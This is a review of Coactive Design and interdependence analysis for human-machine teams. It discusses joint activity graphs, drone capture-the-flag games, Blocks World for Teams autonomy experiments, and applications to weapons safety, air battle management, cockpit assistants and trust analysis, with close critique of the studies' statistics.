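|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the drink | None | Drink | Owner |
| Pick out the can | Drink | Can | Owner or robot |
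| Bring the can | Can, desk | Arrival | Robot |

The last column is not part of the graph, and the engine has to get that information from a separate record of what each party can do. The parent activity is:

deliver = ⟨{choose, pick, bring}, and, {desk}, {delivered}, B⟩

The three bindings in B pass the drink from "choose" to "pick", the can from "pick" to "bring", and the location of the desk from the parent to "bring". The first two also set the order of the work. The "and" means the delivery succeeds only if all three children succeed.

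The owner chooses lemonade, and the software sends her choice to the robot. Before she can tap the right can on her screen, a phone call takes her away from the tablet. Once the software registers that she has stopped taking part, only the robot can still pick out the can. It already has her choice of drink, so it can continue without a new plan.

Switching to the robot makes the task less reliable, because the robot picks the right can only six times in ten. The graph doesn't contain this figure, so the strategy would need it from elsewhere to decide whether to wait for the owner. The designer should therefore keep the assessments used to build the IA table and make them available to the running system.

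If the owner had left before choosing, the robot would have had to wait for an input that only she could supply. If the robot's battery had run out instead, nobody else could have brought her the can. The software could have notified her at once that the delivery had failed, and she could have fetched the drink herself.

All of this depends on the software detecting that a team member has stopped. A machine can report a fault, but a person who puts down a tablet may send no signal. The designer might have to treat a long silence as absence, which would sometimes be wrong.

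The owner might also change her mind while the robot is on its way back. Her new choice is relevant to "bring the can", because her earlier choice determined which can the robot is holding. But the robot has to put that can down before it can pick up another. IHMC's drones had a similar problem.

### Capture the flag

IHMC developed its version of the game for a DARPA programme on teams that work without central control. Each team had drones and stationary "smart mines". The drones tried to find the enemy flag and carry it home, and they could move mines into position. Drones could send an enemy drone back to its base by outnumbering it, and a mine could do the same. Each machine could see only a limited distance, so it benefited from its teammates' reports.

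The simulated teams had three mines and between two and 20 drones. IHMC also ran games with teams of five and six real machines. All the games used the same graph, which shows that the task description did not have to change with team size. But the larger teams differed only in having more drones, so the games didn't test a wide range of team structures.

When the enemy sent attacking drones back to base, their teammates detected that nobody was going after the flag, and a drone with another job took over. If two drones went for the same mine, one gave way and looked for another. Drones planned routes around enemies that only a distant teammate could see, although the designers had written no special behaviour for this. The mines also acted as scouts.

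The problem arose when a drone carrying a mine switched to the flag because a teammate had been put out of action. It kept trying to pick up the flag, but couldn't with the mine still attached. The software had correctly identified a job that needed doing, but had reassigned a drone that wasn't ready for it. *Interdependence design principles in practice* explains that the designers had not specified how to clean up an interrupted delivery. They concluded that such a framework has to deal with interruptions from the start, including what to do with partial results.

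Vignati and colleagues say that their distributed teams did at least as well as fully centralised ones and coped better with lost members and failed communications. They publish no scores, number of games or statistical tests, and report no games in which similar teams used another kind of software. The demonstrations therefore show that machines can use a JAG to change roles, but not how much the graph improves their performance. Because the teams were all machines, the games also did not test whether people could work well with the engine's proposals.

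Johnson and colleagues compare JAGs with other ways of programming behaviour, but only by listing features. One alternative, the behaviour tree, is common in robotics and video games. It typically checks its conditions several times a second, and its parts often share data through a common store. A JAG instead responds to events and has an explicit path for each piece of data, which makes it easier to trace why a machine changed what it was doing. The comparison labels the alternatives "single agent", although Vignati and colleagues acknowledge scattered attempts to extend behaviour trees to several agents.

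### Following a human team

IHMC has also used JAGs to follow people's work in DARPA's Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) programme. In the programme's third study, teams of three people rescued victims in the computer game Minecraft. According to *TRIBE* (2026), each team had a medic, an engineer and a transporter, and played two 17-minute trials, each of which began with two minutes of planning.

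IHMC supplied a component that tracked the players' activities with a graph. According to *Inferring Player and Team Models in a Minecraft Search-and-Rescue Task* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2022), it reported whether a player had discovered, was preparing for, was doing or had completed an activity. The component had to infer this from events in the game, whereas drones can report what they are doing.

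The component's inferences could be rough. In one entry from November 2022, ToMCAT's *minecraft_testbed_message* table records that a player had discovered an area to search. The activity had one child, "get in range". About five milliseconds later, ToMCAT records the same search as complete. The component seems to have counted an area as searched once the player was close enough, whether or not the player had looked at it carefully. A teammate who relied on that record could wrongly assume that no victims were left there.

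In *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*, Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023) tested an adviser program that used reports from IHMC's component and six others. The program treated progress on joint activities as a sign of good coordination, and sent the players encouragement or reminders. The 13 teams that used it had the lowest mission scores in the study and were the worst at finishing tasks they had started. But they had the best score for collective effort, better even than teams with a human adviser.

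These teams had generally shown less skill at the game beforehand, and their adviser intervened less often than the others did. Across the whole study, even teams with human advisers did not do significantly better than teams with no adviser. Pynadath and colleagues admit to "significant guesswork" in setting up the program's model. They did not run the program without IHMC's component, so the poor scores are weak evidence about the value of the graphs.

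Later researchers have used other data from the same study. *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue* (2025) lists transcripts, players' profiles and general measures of team effectiveness as its inputs, while *TRIBE* uses only transcripts. Someone could test the graphs more directly by adding IHMC's reports to one of these models and checking whether its predictions improve.

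### Patterns, simulations and displays

A JAG is useful to a programmer but hard to discuss with a firefighter or nurse who will be on the team. In 2019, Jurriaan van Diggelen and Matthew Johnson proposed team design patterns, which van Tuijn and colleagues describe as intuitive diagrams of how a team arranges its roles, responsibilities and coordination. In *Developing effective and resilient human-agent teamwork using team design patterns*, van Diggelen, Neerincx and colleagues proposed collecting the patterns in a library.

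TU Delft maintains a catalogue that includes patterns for dividing moral decisions between people and machines. It cites a 2021 case study by van Stijn and colleagues in which researchers from several disciplines could use the patterns to describe solutions unambiguously. Schraagen and colleagues have developed patterns for observability, predictability and directability.

For the soda robot, one diagram might show the robot picking out a can while the owner watches and is responsible for stopping a mistake. Another might show the robot working alone after she has left. The owner could look at both and say whether she accepts the second arrangement. The diagrams would show her responsibility for the outcome, which the five elements of a JAG cannot express. However, they would not specify the data that the robot needs to continue, and software could not execute them as they stand.

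*A Network-Based Framework for Modeling and Analyzing Human–Robot Coordination Strategies* (2025) introduces a toolkit that simulates how much work builds up over time, which neither a pattern nor the basic JAG definition shows. The simulation runs before anyone builds a prototype, and the paper demonstrates it on a disaster robotics case. If the soda robot's owner had to pick out cans for ten robots, the simulation could show when requests would start to queue. The designer could then change the strategy in advance, whereas a JAG Engine manages changes that come up during the work.

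People on the team also need to see how the arrangement has changed. *A Framework for Engineering Human/Agent Teaming Systems* uses diagrams to design a team and then shows its human members information about the team's goals and roles while they work. Vignati and colleagues allow for a user interface but do not specify what it should show. In the soda example, the owner might return from her call and tap a can without knowing that the robot had already chosen one.

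## Testing what more autonomy does to a team

Johnson and colleagues expected that giving a machine more autonomy would make it easier to manage but make its behavior harder to follow. They thought that, past a certain point, this difficulty would cancel out the benefit and the team would stop improving. They tested this in their 2012 experiment, in which people played Blocks World for Teams (BW4T) with a software agent.

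### The game

BW4T is a team version of Blocks World, a classic planning problem in artificial intelligence in which a program stacks blocks in a given order. In BW4T, the game used in the developers' pilot study, players search nine rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them in a set order. Each player carries one block at a time and cannot see the other players, and only one player can be in a room at a time. A block is lost if a player drops it in a hallway or delivers it out of order.

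Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues explain in *RT4T*, a 2015 workshop paper, that they hid the players from each other to make them coordinate through messages, which a researcher can record. Glances and other silent cues are much harder to measure. The colour sequence determines how much the players depend on each other. Two players who have to deliver six red blocks barely need to talk, but if the sequence has six different colours, each player needs to know which one the other is fetching.

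One player could finish the task alone, so the coordination is opportunistic in Coactive Design's terms. It mainly keeps players from searching the same room twice or fetching the same block. Teams can consist of people, software agents or both. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), a review of such testbeds, found no apparent limit on team size.

### Four versions of one agent

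For the 2012 experiment, Johnson and colleagues recruited 24 students at Delft, aged 19 to 39. Each participant moved their own avatar and gave commands to one agent. They practised until they could complete a simplified game, then played once with each of four versions of the agent, which the researchers called treatments:

| Treatment | Commands available to the person | Decisions left to the agent |
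|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single actions, such as going to a room, entering it or picking up a block | None |
| 2 | Combined actions, such as going to a room and entering it | None |
| 3 | Find a colour, or deliver it | Which room to search |
| 4 | Achieve the goal | Which room to search, and whether to look for a block or deliver one |

The agent remembered everything it had seen and never made a mistake. It searched the nearest unsearched room first, because most human players had done the same and the researchers wanted its behaviour to be easy to understand. In every treatment, it reported only that it had completed a command, and did not tell the person what it had found or would do next.

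These choices were meant to exclude over-trust and under-use, two of the four failures in the researchers' diagram of autonomy, and leave only burden and opacity. People could not over-trust the agent because it made no errors. Each version also accepted only the highest-level commands it could handle, so people could not under-use a capable agent by steering it step by step.

The researchers ranked the treatments partly by neglect tolerance, or how long the person could ignore the agent. Sheridan and Verplank's scale was little help in separating treatments 1 and 2, since the person makes every decision in both. Neglect tolerance separates them easily, because an agent told to go to a room and enter it stays busy longer than one that stops at the door. The tolerance is infinite in treatment 4, since the agent can finish the game by itself.

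Neglect tolerance has a weakness in joint work, however. An agent that chooses its own block may fetch the same colour as its partner. It stays productive by the standard of its own task, but the team gains nothing from the trip.

### Burden and opacity

After the four games, the participants ranked the treatments by how demanding the agent was, how aware they had been of its current and future actions, and how much they would like to play with that version again. The researchers compared the rankings with a Friedman test, which gives a larger chi-square value when people's rankings are more alike. Any value above 7.8 was statistically significant.

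Dividing the chi-square value by its maximum gives Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). With 24 people and four treatments, the maximum is 24 × (4 − 1) = 72.

| Ranking | Result | Chi-square | Kendall's W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden | Fell as autonomy rose | 34.2 | 0.48 |
| Opacity | Rose as autonomy rose | 49.7 | 0.69 |
| Preference | Treatment 3 came first | 22.2 | 0.31 |

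The participants agreed most about opacity and least about which agent they preferred. They gave fewer commands as autonomy rose, which is consistent with their rankings of burden.

Both trends were as predicted, but the experiment's design almost guaranteed them. In treatment 1 the person orders every movement, so they almost certainly know what the agent is doing. In treatment 4 a single command starts the whole game, and the agent doesn't report what it is doing as it plays. The rankings confirm that people noticed these differences, but not whether the differences harmed the team's work.

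### Whether performance suffered

The average completion time improved at first and then worsened as autonomy increased, which the researchers had predicted. But the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues suggest that the effect was too small to detect, because times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run while a mistake such as duplicated work added perhaps 30 seconds.

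This explanation is plausible. If 160 seconds is a standard deviation and each person's runs vary independently, the experiment would have needed about 450 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 30-second difference between two treatments.

The researchers also report that treatment 4 was not the fastest for 83 per cent of participants. This is weak evidence against full autonomy, because even if all four treatments were equally fast, each would fail to be the fastest for 75 per cent of people. The reported figure is 20 of the 24 participants, when chance alone would give 18. A result at least this unfavourable to treatment 4 would occur by chance about one time in four. If there were no ties, the other three treatments were not the fastest for an average of 72 per cent of participants.

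The players lost only ten boxes in the 96 games, five of them in treatment 4 and three in treatment 1. The researchers attribute the treatment 1 losses to workload and the treatment 4 losses to opacity. These explanations may be right, but if every treatment were equally risky, treatment 4 would still have five or more of the ten losses about 8 per cent of the time.

The agent also got in its partner's way at room doors far more often in treatment 4 than in any other. This is better evidence of poor coordination, although waiting at a door can sometimes be the quickest option. Nearly all the time both players spent holding the same colour was also in treatment 4. In treatment 3 the person chose the agent's colour, so the person could easily avoid duplication.

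The agent spent much less time idle as its autonomy increased, but the team did not reliably finish sooner. Johnson and colleagues conclude that keeping an agent busy does not in itself improve performance. As support, they note that the numbers of rooms entered and boxes delivered hardly changed. The number of boxes could not have changed much, because every game ended when the team had delivered the sequence. The number of rooms is harder to reconcile with their account, since players who unknowingly searched the same rooms should have entered more rooms in total.

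### What the participants preferred

Fifteen of the 24 participants (63 per cent) thought treatment 3 performed best, and four (17 per cent) chose treatment 4. If people had picked at random, 15 or more would have chosen treatment 3 only about once in 9,000 experiments. The preference is therefore real, even though the completion times do not show that treatment 3 was faster.

The participants' reasons included that the agent in treatment 3 was predictable, that they could anticipate it, and that it was "automatic, but still have control". Some also mentioned low burden, although treatment 4 needed fewer commands. The researchers suggest that giving orders may not be the only kind of burden. Another could be the effort of working out what a silent partner is doing. Other participants called treatment 3 the cleverest, although the agent in treatment 4 was more autonomous.

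In 2012 the researchers concluded that more autonomy "does not always improve performance". The preferences, the blocked doors and the lack of a significant gain in speed are all consistent with this. The 2015 account goes further and describes an inflection in completion times after which performance decreased. The data do not support that claim, because the apparent inflection may be due to chance.

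### The missing treatments

The experiment's main limitation is that no treatment combined high autonomy with support for coordination. Johnson and colleagues deliberately left this support out, arguing that equally opaque systems were common in practice, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of autonomy from those of opacity.

Treatment 4 differs from treatment 3 in two ways. The person no longer knows which colour the agent is fetching, which in Coactive Design is a loss of observability and predictability, and no longer chooses the colour, which is a loss of directability. A drop in preference could come from either change.

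Two further treatments would have helped, repeating treatments 3 and 4 with agents that announced which block they were fetching and took account of the person's announcements. If the messages removed most of the disadvantage of treatment 4, the agent's silence would be the likely cause of that disadvantage. If people still disliked treatment 4 with the messages, the reason might be that they wanted to make the decision themselves.

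The agent in treatment 4 could complete the game without a partner, but nobody reported how long it took alone. Without that time, we can't tell whether the human player helped the agent or slowed it down.

### How people coordinated with each other

The group's pilot study with all-human teams suggests that support for coordination might consist of optional updates, such as a message that somebody had picked up a block. Most of the players' messages were of this kind, and Johnson and colleagues take their frequency as a sign of their importance.

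The frequency of the messages may not show how useful they were, however, and the study had only twelve participants. The teams of two, three, four, five, six and eight had 28 places in total, so some people must have played in more than one team. Their habits in a later game could reflect practice as well as team size or the colour sequence. To find out how much the messages helped, a researcher would have to restrict them and see whether the team slowed down.

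### An agent that explains its actions

Maaike Harbers of Delft and several of the developers of Coactive Design then built a more communicative agent. It was close to the missing version of treatment 4, because it planned its own work and also coordinated with its partner. *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork* (Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) describes how the agent told the person which blocks it had seen and which room it was going to. It also adjusted its plan to the person's messages, leaving out any room the person planned to search and moving on to the next colour when the person was delivering a block.

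Sixteen people played with this agent twice. In one game it reported only its observations and actions. In the other it also gave the goal of each action, so instead of just "I am going to Room B3", it said it was going there to search for an orange block. Players were told what the agent was doing in both games, so the experiment tested the value of also telling them why.

The explanations made no measurable difference to speed. Teams took an average of 596 seconds with them and 593 seconds without them (p = 0.95). However, the standard deviations were about 100 seconds, so a study of 16 people could easily have missed a difference of a minute.

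The explanations did affect the players' experience. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their understanding of what the agent was doing at 6.1 with explanations and 5.1 without (p = 0.03). This was the only significant result among four questions about understanding, so it needs confirmation. Answers about the amount of information showed a clearer difference. Of the 16 participants, 15 thought the agent gave just enough information when it explained itself, while ten thought it gave too little when it did not.

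Harbers and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lack of an effect on time. Reading longer messages may have taken as much time as the information saved. Players mostly assumed, correctly, that the agent was cooperative, so they had little to learn from its explanations. They could also often infer its goal from its actions. Some players lost time by confusing similar colours, such as yellow and light green, which added to the variation in times.

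The researchers propose repeating the experiment with a less capable agent, such as a colour-blind one, to see whether explanations help people adapt to its limits. *Blocks World for Teams*, the software's documentation, describes an editor for setting each robot's abilities and handicaps, so the testbed suits such a study. They also planned to compare their agent with one that did not communicate at all. That comparison would be more useful for interpreting the 2012 experiment, because the agent in treatment 4 did not tell people its purpose or its current action.

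Participants' ratings of performance had low or negative correlations with actual performance, which Harbers and colleagues call surprising. They do not say how they scored actual performance for this calculation. If they used completion time, a negative correlation would mean that people rated faster games higher and so judged correctly. If not, the 63 per cent who judged treatment 3 the best performer may have been describing how pleasant it was to play.

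### Which information helps

If an agent can send only a few messages, its designer has to choose whether it reports what it knows about the world or what it plans to do. Singh, Sonenberg and Miller compared the two in BW4T, using teams of only software agents. Communicating intentions contributed most to performance when the task involved a high level of interdependence, while sharing world knowledge contributed more when the level was low.

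This fits the game. If the order of the colours hardly matters, the main difficulty is finding the blocks, so reporting their locations saves searching. If the order is strict, the players also have to avoid fetching the same block, so each needs to know the other's plan. Communication in the all-human teams had shifted similarly, from block locations to progress, as the sequences became more complex.

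*Compositionality of Team Mental Models in Relation to Sharedness and Team Performance*, an earlier paper by Jonker, van Riemsdijk and colleagues, also argued that some parts of a team's shared knowledge matter more than others, depending on the circumstances. Some of the developers of Coactive Design were among its co-authors. Both studies are consistent with Coactive Design's advice to use a team's interdependence to determine what information it shares.

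Software agents don't get distracted or tired of reading, so results from them may not apply to people. But two studies of human-agent teams cited in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (2022) had similar results. In one, sharing the intent or goal raised performance most. In the other, teams improved when agents communicated both beliefs and goals but sent few messages.

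Teams that coordinate by message also run the risk that messages get lost. In *The performance Impact of Communication Failure in BlocksWorld for Teams*, a Delft master's thesis, van den Oever designed four teams of software agents that differed only in how they communicated, then made some of their messages disappear. All four teams did better than a single agent when no messages were lost, but a team could be slower than one agent working alone when some were.

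Lost messages leave the agents with conflicting beliefs. Suppose one agent delivers a red block but its message does not arrive. A second agent may then bring another red block, which the game removes because it is out of order. If the sequence needs that block later, the team can no longer finish. Van den Oever also found that agents obstructed each other about equally often whether few or many messages failed. A designer who makes a team depend on messages therefore has to provide a way to check them.

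### Predicting what the agent will do

In *Influence of shared information on predictability in human-agent teams*, Nagy, Verhagen and colleagues at Delft (2021) tested whether different messages make an agent easier to predict. They assigned each of 27 people to one of four agents in a version of BW4T. They paused the game at set moments, such as just before the agent went to a room, and asked the player what the agent would do next.

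| Information the agent shared | Participants | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the world | 7 | 82% |
| Its actions | 7 | 89% |
| Both | 7 | 85% |
| Both, with explanations | 6 | 89% |

The differences were not significant. Even the lowest score was above 80 per cent, which left little room for better information to help. The groups were also so small that one or two experienced players could have changed an average. The researchers found that people's technical background and experience with the testbed strongly affected how predictable the agent seemed. This study again included no agent that shared nothing.

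In the two-person trial run before the experiment, the agent worked much faster than its human partners, and its messages arrived so quickly that the humans found the task overwhelming. Nagy and colleagues slowed the agent down and left two seconds between messages. An agent can therefore be hard to follow even when it reports everything it does, which supports the method's aim of sufficient rather than maximum observability.

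Predictability in Coactive Design also means that the machine can predict the person. Van der Kruk, Jorge and colleagues (2021) studied this in the same testbed. They had people share either their intentions or their knowledge of the world and recorded how well the agent could anticipate them.

### Changing the agent's autonomy during the work

*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024) compared four fixed levels of autonomy with an agent that changed its level to suit the situation. A person and a robot sorted books, threw away rubbish and filed documents in a simulated office. Only the person could pick up the documents and only the robot could pick up their labels, which made filing a case of required interdependence, unlike BW4T, where either player could have done everything.

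The levels differed mainly in how much initiative the robot took. For example, if the doorbell rang for a delivery while the robot was sorting rubbish, it ignored the bell with no autonomy and asked what to do with low autonomy. With moderate autonomy, it suggested answering and waited for approval. With high autonomy, it answered the door and informed the person. The person could overrule the robot at every level.

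The adaptive robot chose among these responses according to five considerations:

- its confidence that it could do the job correctly
- the consequences of failing
- what the person seemed to be doing
- which of them would do the job better
- whether its plan required the person to change theirs

For example, the robot brought the label if it was sure which colour the person needed, and asked if it was unsure. The researchers deliberately made the robot misjudge the colour sometimes, whereas the 2012 agent made no errors.

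Fifty people took part, ten in each condition, and each played three eight-minute games. A finished folder or sorted book earned five points, and a piece of rubbish earned one. The last column shows how strongly participants agreed, on a five-point scale, that the agent was intelligent.

| Robot's autonomy | Mean score | Mean number of commands | Rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 206.0 | 30 | 2.1 |
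| Low | 197.4 | 31 | 2.1 |
| Moderate | 203.3 | 19 | 2.6 |
| High | 210.9 | 16 | 2.6 |
| Adaptive | 220.0 | 17.5 | 3.6 |

The paper's abstract presents the adaptive robot's team performance as the best, but no difference in score was significant. The adaptive robot led the high-autonomy robot by about nine points, less than the value of two books. Its only significant advantage was a higher intelligence rating than the robot with no autonomy received.

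Teams with the high-autonomy and adaptive robots accepted significantly more deliveries than the other teams. Participants could not always see the doorbell, so this suggests a benefit of letting a machine act when its partner may not notice an event. However, if the researchers treated each person's three games as independent, their tests would overstate the certainty of this result.

These findings bear on the treatment missing from the 2012 experiment. The high-autonomy robot could act by itself, but its partner could also observe and redirect it. Under those conditions, high autonomy showed no sign of harming the team, even though the robot made errors. Johnson and colleagues would predict this result, but this study did not include an equally autonomous robot without such support, so it cannot show that the support was the reason.

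The robot's messages were often ineffective. Participants responded to only 27 per cent of the low-autonomy robot's questions, and some said they had missed messages because they were busy. They also disliked suggestions that they change their own work. One objected that these were "going against my own plans", and another was already on the way to the door when the robot asked them to answer it. In this case the robot needed to understand its partner better before trying to direct them.

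People often compensated for the robot's mistakes. When it brought the wrong label, most gave it a new command or found a document that matched the label. This kept the team's score up but made the score a poor measure of how well the robot had coordinated. The researchers acknowledge that a task with more serious errors might show a clearer difference between the conditions.

### Work from 2025

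More recently, researchers have looked beyond speed. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) consider settings such as firefighting, where an agent may be able to do most of a task alone but someone still has to answer for the result. They propose combining high autonomy with meaningful human control, for example by having the agent allocate the moral decisions. In their subtitle, they recommend that the agent raise human involvement and explain the potential consequences. A more autonomous agent could finish such a task sooner and still be a worse teammate if it made a decision that its human partner should have made.

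Other researchers have moved to richer simulations. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes Overcooked-AI, a cooperative cooking game, as the best-known testbed for this kind of research but too simple to represent many tasks. The paper presents an alternative built in Minecraft that runs in a web browser, with a tool that helps people review a mission after playing it.

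In the 2024 office study, participants first rated the cooperativeness of the robot with no autonomy at 4.3 out of 5, but lowered this to 3.0 after watching recordings of their own games. They had apparently missed some of its shortcomings while they were busy playing. Questionnaire ratings given straight after a game, as in the 2012 experiment, may therefore differ from those given after a replay.

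## How others have used and extended the analysis

The Blocks World for Teams experiments tested ideas behind Coactive Design, but not whether the interdependence analysis (IA) table is useful to people outside the originators' robotics projects. Others have since applied the table to weapons safety, air combat and airliner cockpits, and researchers at Delft have extended it to cover trust. Nearly all of them changed the table to suit their own application.

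### Machine learning in weapons

The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity certifies the US Navy's weapons as safe. Its evaluators must inspect the code of any software function they rate as critical. This is impractical for machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from training data, because evaluators can learn little from the code about how the program reaches its answers. The rating depends partly on "autonomy", which here means running without human intervention. If a person can intervene, evaluators can give the function a lower rating and skip the inspection.

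In *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (2021), Bruce Nagy, an engineer at the Naval Air Warfare Center, and Scot Miller of the Naval Postgraduate School used the IA table to look for places where a person could intervene. They count 31 possible root causes of failure and at least 15 weapon functions, which gives at least 465 combinations to assess.

Their example is an unclassified stand-in for a weapon. A truck carries two robots to a delivery zone, and the robots then take packages to one or two recipients. Nagy and Miller filled in the table themselves, with 15 numbered capacities. They considered only one team role alternative, in which the robot performs and a person supports it. They also named the component of the robot that does each job, so that an evaluator can see where machine learning is involved. Three of the rows are:

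| Capacity | Component | Supporter | How the person can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best input data for planning | Naive Bayes algorithm | Safety evaluator | Check on a statistical display that the inputs make sense |
| Estimate probabilities and missing data | Random forest algorithm | Safety evaluator | Check evidence that the estimates are useful |
| Identify the customer | Computer vision | User and recipient | Compare the robot's identification with its camera picture |

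For the first row, Nagy and Miller conclude that the algorithm is not very critical, because a person who sees a poor result can run it again or supply data directly. For the third row, they warn that a human check may not be feasible in other systems, and that the Navy might then have to accept the risk.

The first two rows name the evaluator as the supporter, but an evaluator who certifies a weapon is not normally there when somebody uses it. The algorithm has less autonomy in service only if its user can make the same check in the time available. The benefit also depends on how many mistakes the person catches, though the table names the same supporter regardless. If a program misidentifies one target in ten, a reviewer who catches half of the errors reduces the rate to 5 per cent, and one who catches nine in ten reduces it to 1 per cent.

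Nagy and Miller partly recognise this problem. They say that the authority to approve a result is meaningless if users cannot judge how well the algorithm performs under real conditions. They therefore suggest that the display show where the random forest lacked data and how it filled the gap.

The analysis did not change the robots' interface, which Nagy had already designed with knowledge of interdependence analysis. Nobody tested whether the human checks would work. Nagy and Miller say the method does "not completely" solve the problem of evaluating machine learning in weapons, but they think it helps evaluators ask more specific questions. They recommend adding a column for suspected root causes of failure, and suggest that the Navy consider requiring an interdependence analysis with every system submitted for certification.

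### A table that changes during a battle

Peterson, McGuirl and colleagues (2021), in *Viewing Air Battle Management Through the Lens of Interdependence*, turned the IA table into a decision aid for air battle managers, who assign aircraft to tasks while fuel, weapons, weather and enemy positions change. Most of the researchers were at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, outside the group that developed Coactive Design.

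The researchers built the table in Excel. Each row was part of a mission, and the columns covered each aircraft's weapons and sensors. Software recoloured the cells after every update to show which aircraft could do which job. When the operator assigned an aircraft to a task, the software greyed out the other tasks that aircraft could not do at the same time. It also outlined the most capable aircraft for each task in dark blue.

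Eight recent graduates of the air battle management course took part in a simulation, four with the aid and four without it. Both groups had the usual map and aircraft information. They worked through three scenarios with ten updates each, and the researchers compared their decisions with an expert's answers.

- In a strike on a stationary target, all four people with the aid completed the mission. Three without it abandoned the mission, and the fourth could not find an aircraft to assess the damage.
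- In a strike on a moving target, the weather eventually made the target impossible to detect. All four people with the aid responded correctly, but three of the four without it left aircraft over the target in extreme weather.
- In the defence of an airfield, a growing number of enemy aircraft led to the most errors. People with the aid quickly saw which aircraft could fight, while most of the others hesitated and made wrong assumptions.

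The group without the aid made more errors of every type overall. Peterson and colleagues report no significance tests, but the first result would be unlikely by chance. If four of the eight people were going to complete the mission regardless of the aid, the chance that all four would be in the aided group is one in 70. For the second result, the corresponding chance is one in 14.

The aid as a whole probably helped novices, but these results do not show that information about interdependence was the reason. The aid also kept track of assignments, recommended aircraft and showed how weather affected them. In the second scenario, the people without the aid did not know the weather limits of their aircraft, which an ordinary list could have supplied. A better comparison would give both groups the same facts and recommendations, and show only one group how the aircraft could support each other.

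In the experiment, the table helped people assign work during a mission, whereas in Coactive Design a designer uses it to decide what a machine must be able to do. Peterson and colleagues leave teams with artificial agents to future work.

### Digital assistants for pilots and air traffic controllers

The SafeTeam Consortium's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from a European aviation project, presents a method for engineers with little or no knowledge of human factors, the study of how people work with technology. The method combines parts of Coactive Design with the four stages of automation proposed by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. It was meant to achieve 80 per cent of the results for 20 per cent of the cost.

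The designer first draws a task hierarchy of the current work and colours each task according to who does it. The designer then redraws the hierarchy to include the new assistant, using seven design principles. Two of these closely follow observability and directability, and others cover workload, trust and ethics. The first principle requires everyone to share a common goal, although joint activity as Klein and colleagues define it does not require one.

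Finally, the designer moves the new and affected steps into a table, records how each depends on the others, and adds risks and possible remedies. The example rows below are simplified from the project's table for an assistant that predicts unstable approaches, in which an aircraft is not properly under control as it nears the runway. A go-around means abandoning the landing and climbing away.

| Step | Change | Main risks | Proposed response |
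|---|---|---|---|
| Predict an unstable approach | New | A false alarm causes an unnecessary go-around, or a missed warning makes a dangerous approach seem safe | To be decided |
| Monitor the aircraft's speed | Affected by the prediction | The monitoring pilot becomes complacent, or strict limits produce nuisance alerts | Regular training and suitable alert limits |
| Announce the plan to the other pilot | Affected by the assistant | The pilots misunderstand each other | Training and standard terminology |

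The table shows that an apparently separate prediction can affect how pilots monitor the aircraft and talk to each other. But the response to a wrong prediction, the most direct danger, is still undecided. With an original IA table, the designer would consider whether a pilot could make the prediction more reliable. If so, the designer would work out what the pilot needs to see, such as the readings behind the warning, and how the pilot could correct the prediction. SafeTeam's table doesn't lead the designer to consider this because it has no column for supporting team members.

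The SafeTeam Consortium developed its method alongside two projects, the landing assistant and an assistant for en-route air traffic control, and both project teams used early versions. The air traffic project showed that designers needed more specific instructions, and both projects led the consortium to add questions about risk. The consortium says the final version is untested, and its report does not compare assistants designed with and without the method.

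### Adding trust to the table

A robot may be able to do a job without being a good choice for it. Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, two of the method's originators, addressed this in their 2021 chapter *The Role of Interdependence in Trust*. According to Centeio Jorge and colleagues, the chapter adds trust to the IA table as another dimension to consider for each relationship, but considers only trust in the performer. For the soda robot, this would cover whether its owner can rely on it to pick out the right can, but not whether the robot can rely on her to watch for mistakes.

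Centeio Jorge and colleagues also thought that a single judgement of trust was too broad to assess or update easily. Based on Falcone and Castelfranchi's work on trust, their interdependence and trust analysis (ITA) divides it into three questions: whether a party can do the task, whether it will, and whether external factors, such as rules and resources, allow it. The designer answers these for the person alone, the machine alone and the two together, and a "no" to any question rules out that option.

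Their worked example is a person and a kitchen robot making fries. The robot may not hold a knife, which gives the following result for chopping the potatoes:

| Performer | Can? | Will? | Do external factors allow it? | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robot alone | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Both together | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The table then shows which of five arrangements are possible. Either party can work alone or with optional support, or the two must work together. For chopping, the only possible arrangement is for the person to work alone. When several are possible, the designer chooses among them.

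Asking about willingness adds information that the original colours leave out. In the fries example, the person can peel potatoes but refuses to do it alone. An original IA table would rate this person green for peeling, so a designer might assign them a job they would not do. Willingness can also depend on the role. Someone might happily carry a light box alone and dislike carrying it with a robot, but welcome the robot's help with a heavy one.

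The extension loses some information about support, however. To shorten the table, Centeio Jorge and colleagues assume that one party can support the other in a task only if the two can perform it together. This rules out support from the robot during chopping, even though it could pass potatoes or clear away the peelings. They acknowledge that support ideally needs its own analysis, which the longer first version included, and suggest that software agents could still use that version.

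The three questions can also overlap. The researchers list a person's emotional state as an external factor, but in their example they record a fear of getting burnt as unwillingness to fry. One participant in their firefighting trial was also unsure whether to consider external factors when judging willingness. Two designers could therefore agree about the person but put the "no" in different columns. The choice of column matters because a designer might respond to fear with training or a splash guard, but to a legal ban by assigning the job to someone else.

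The trial concerned a robot that the firefighters' department already operated from a tablet. Four of the five participants thought the table could support planning, and four thought it could help people design the robot. One liked being able to use the table to explain that a machine was capable and willing but that people could not let it act. The trial produced a completed table and opinions about it, but it did not add new robot behaviour or measure a team at work.

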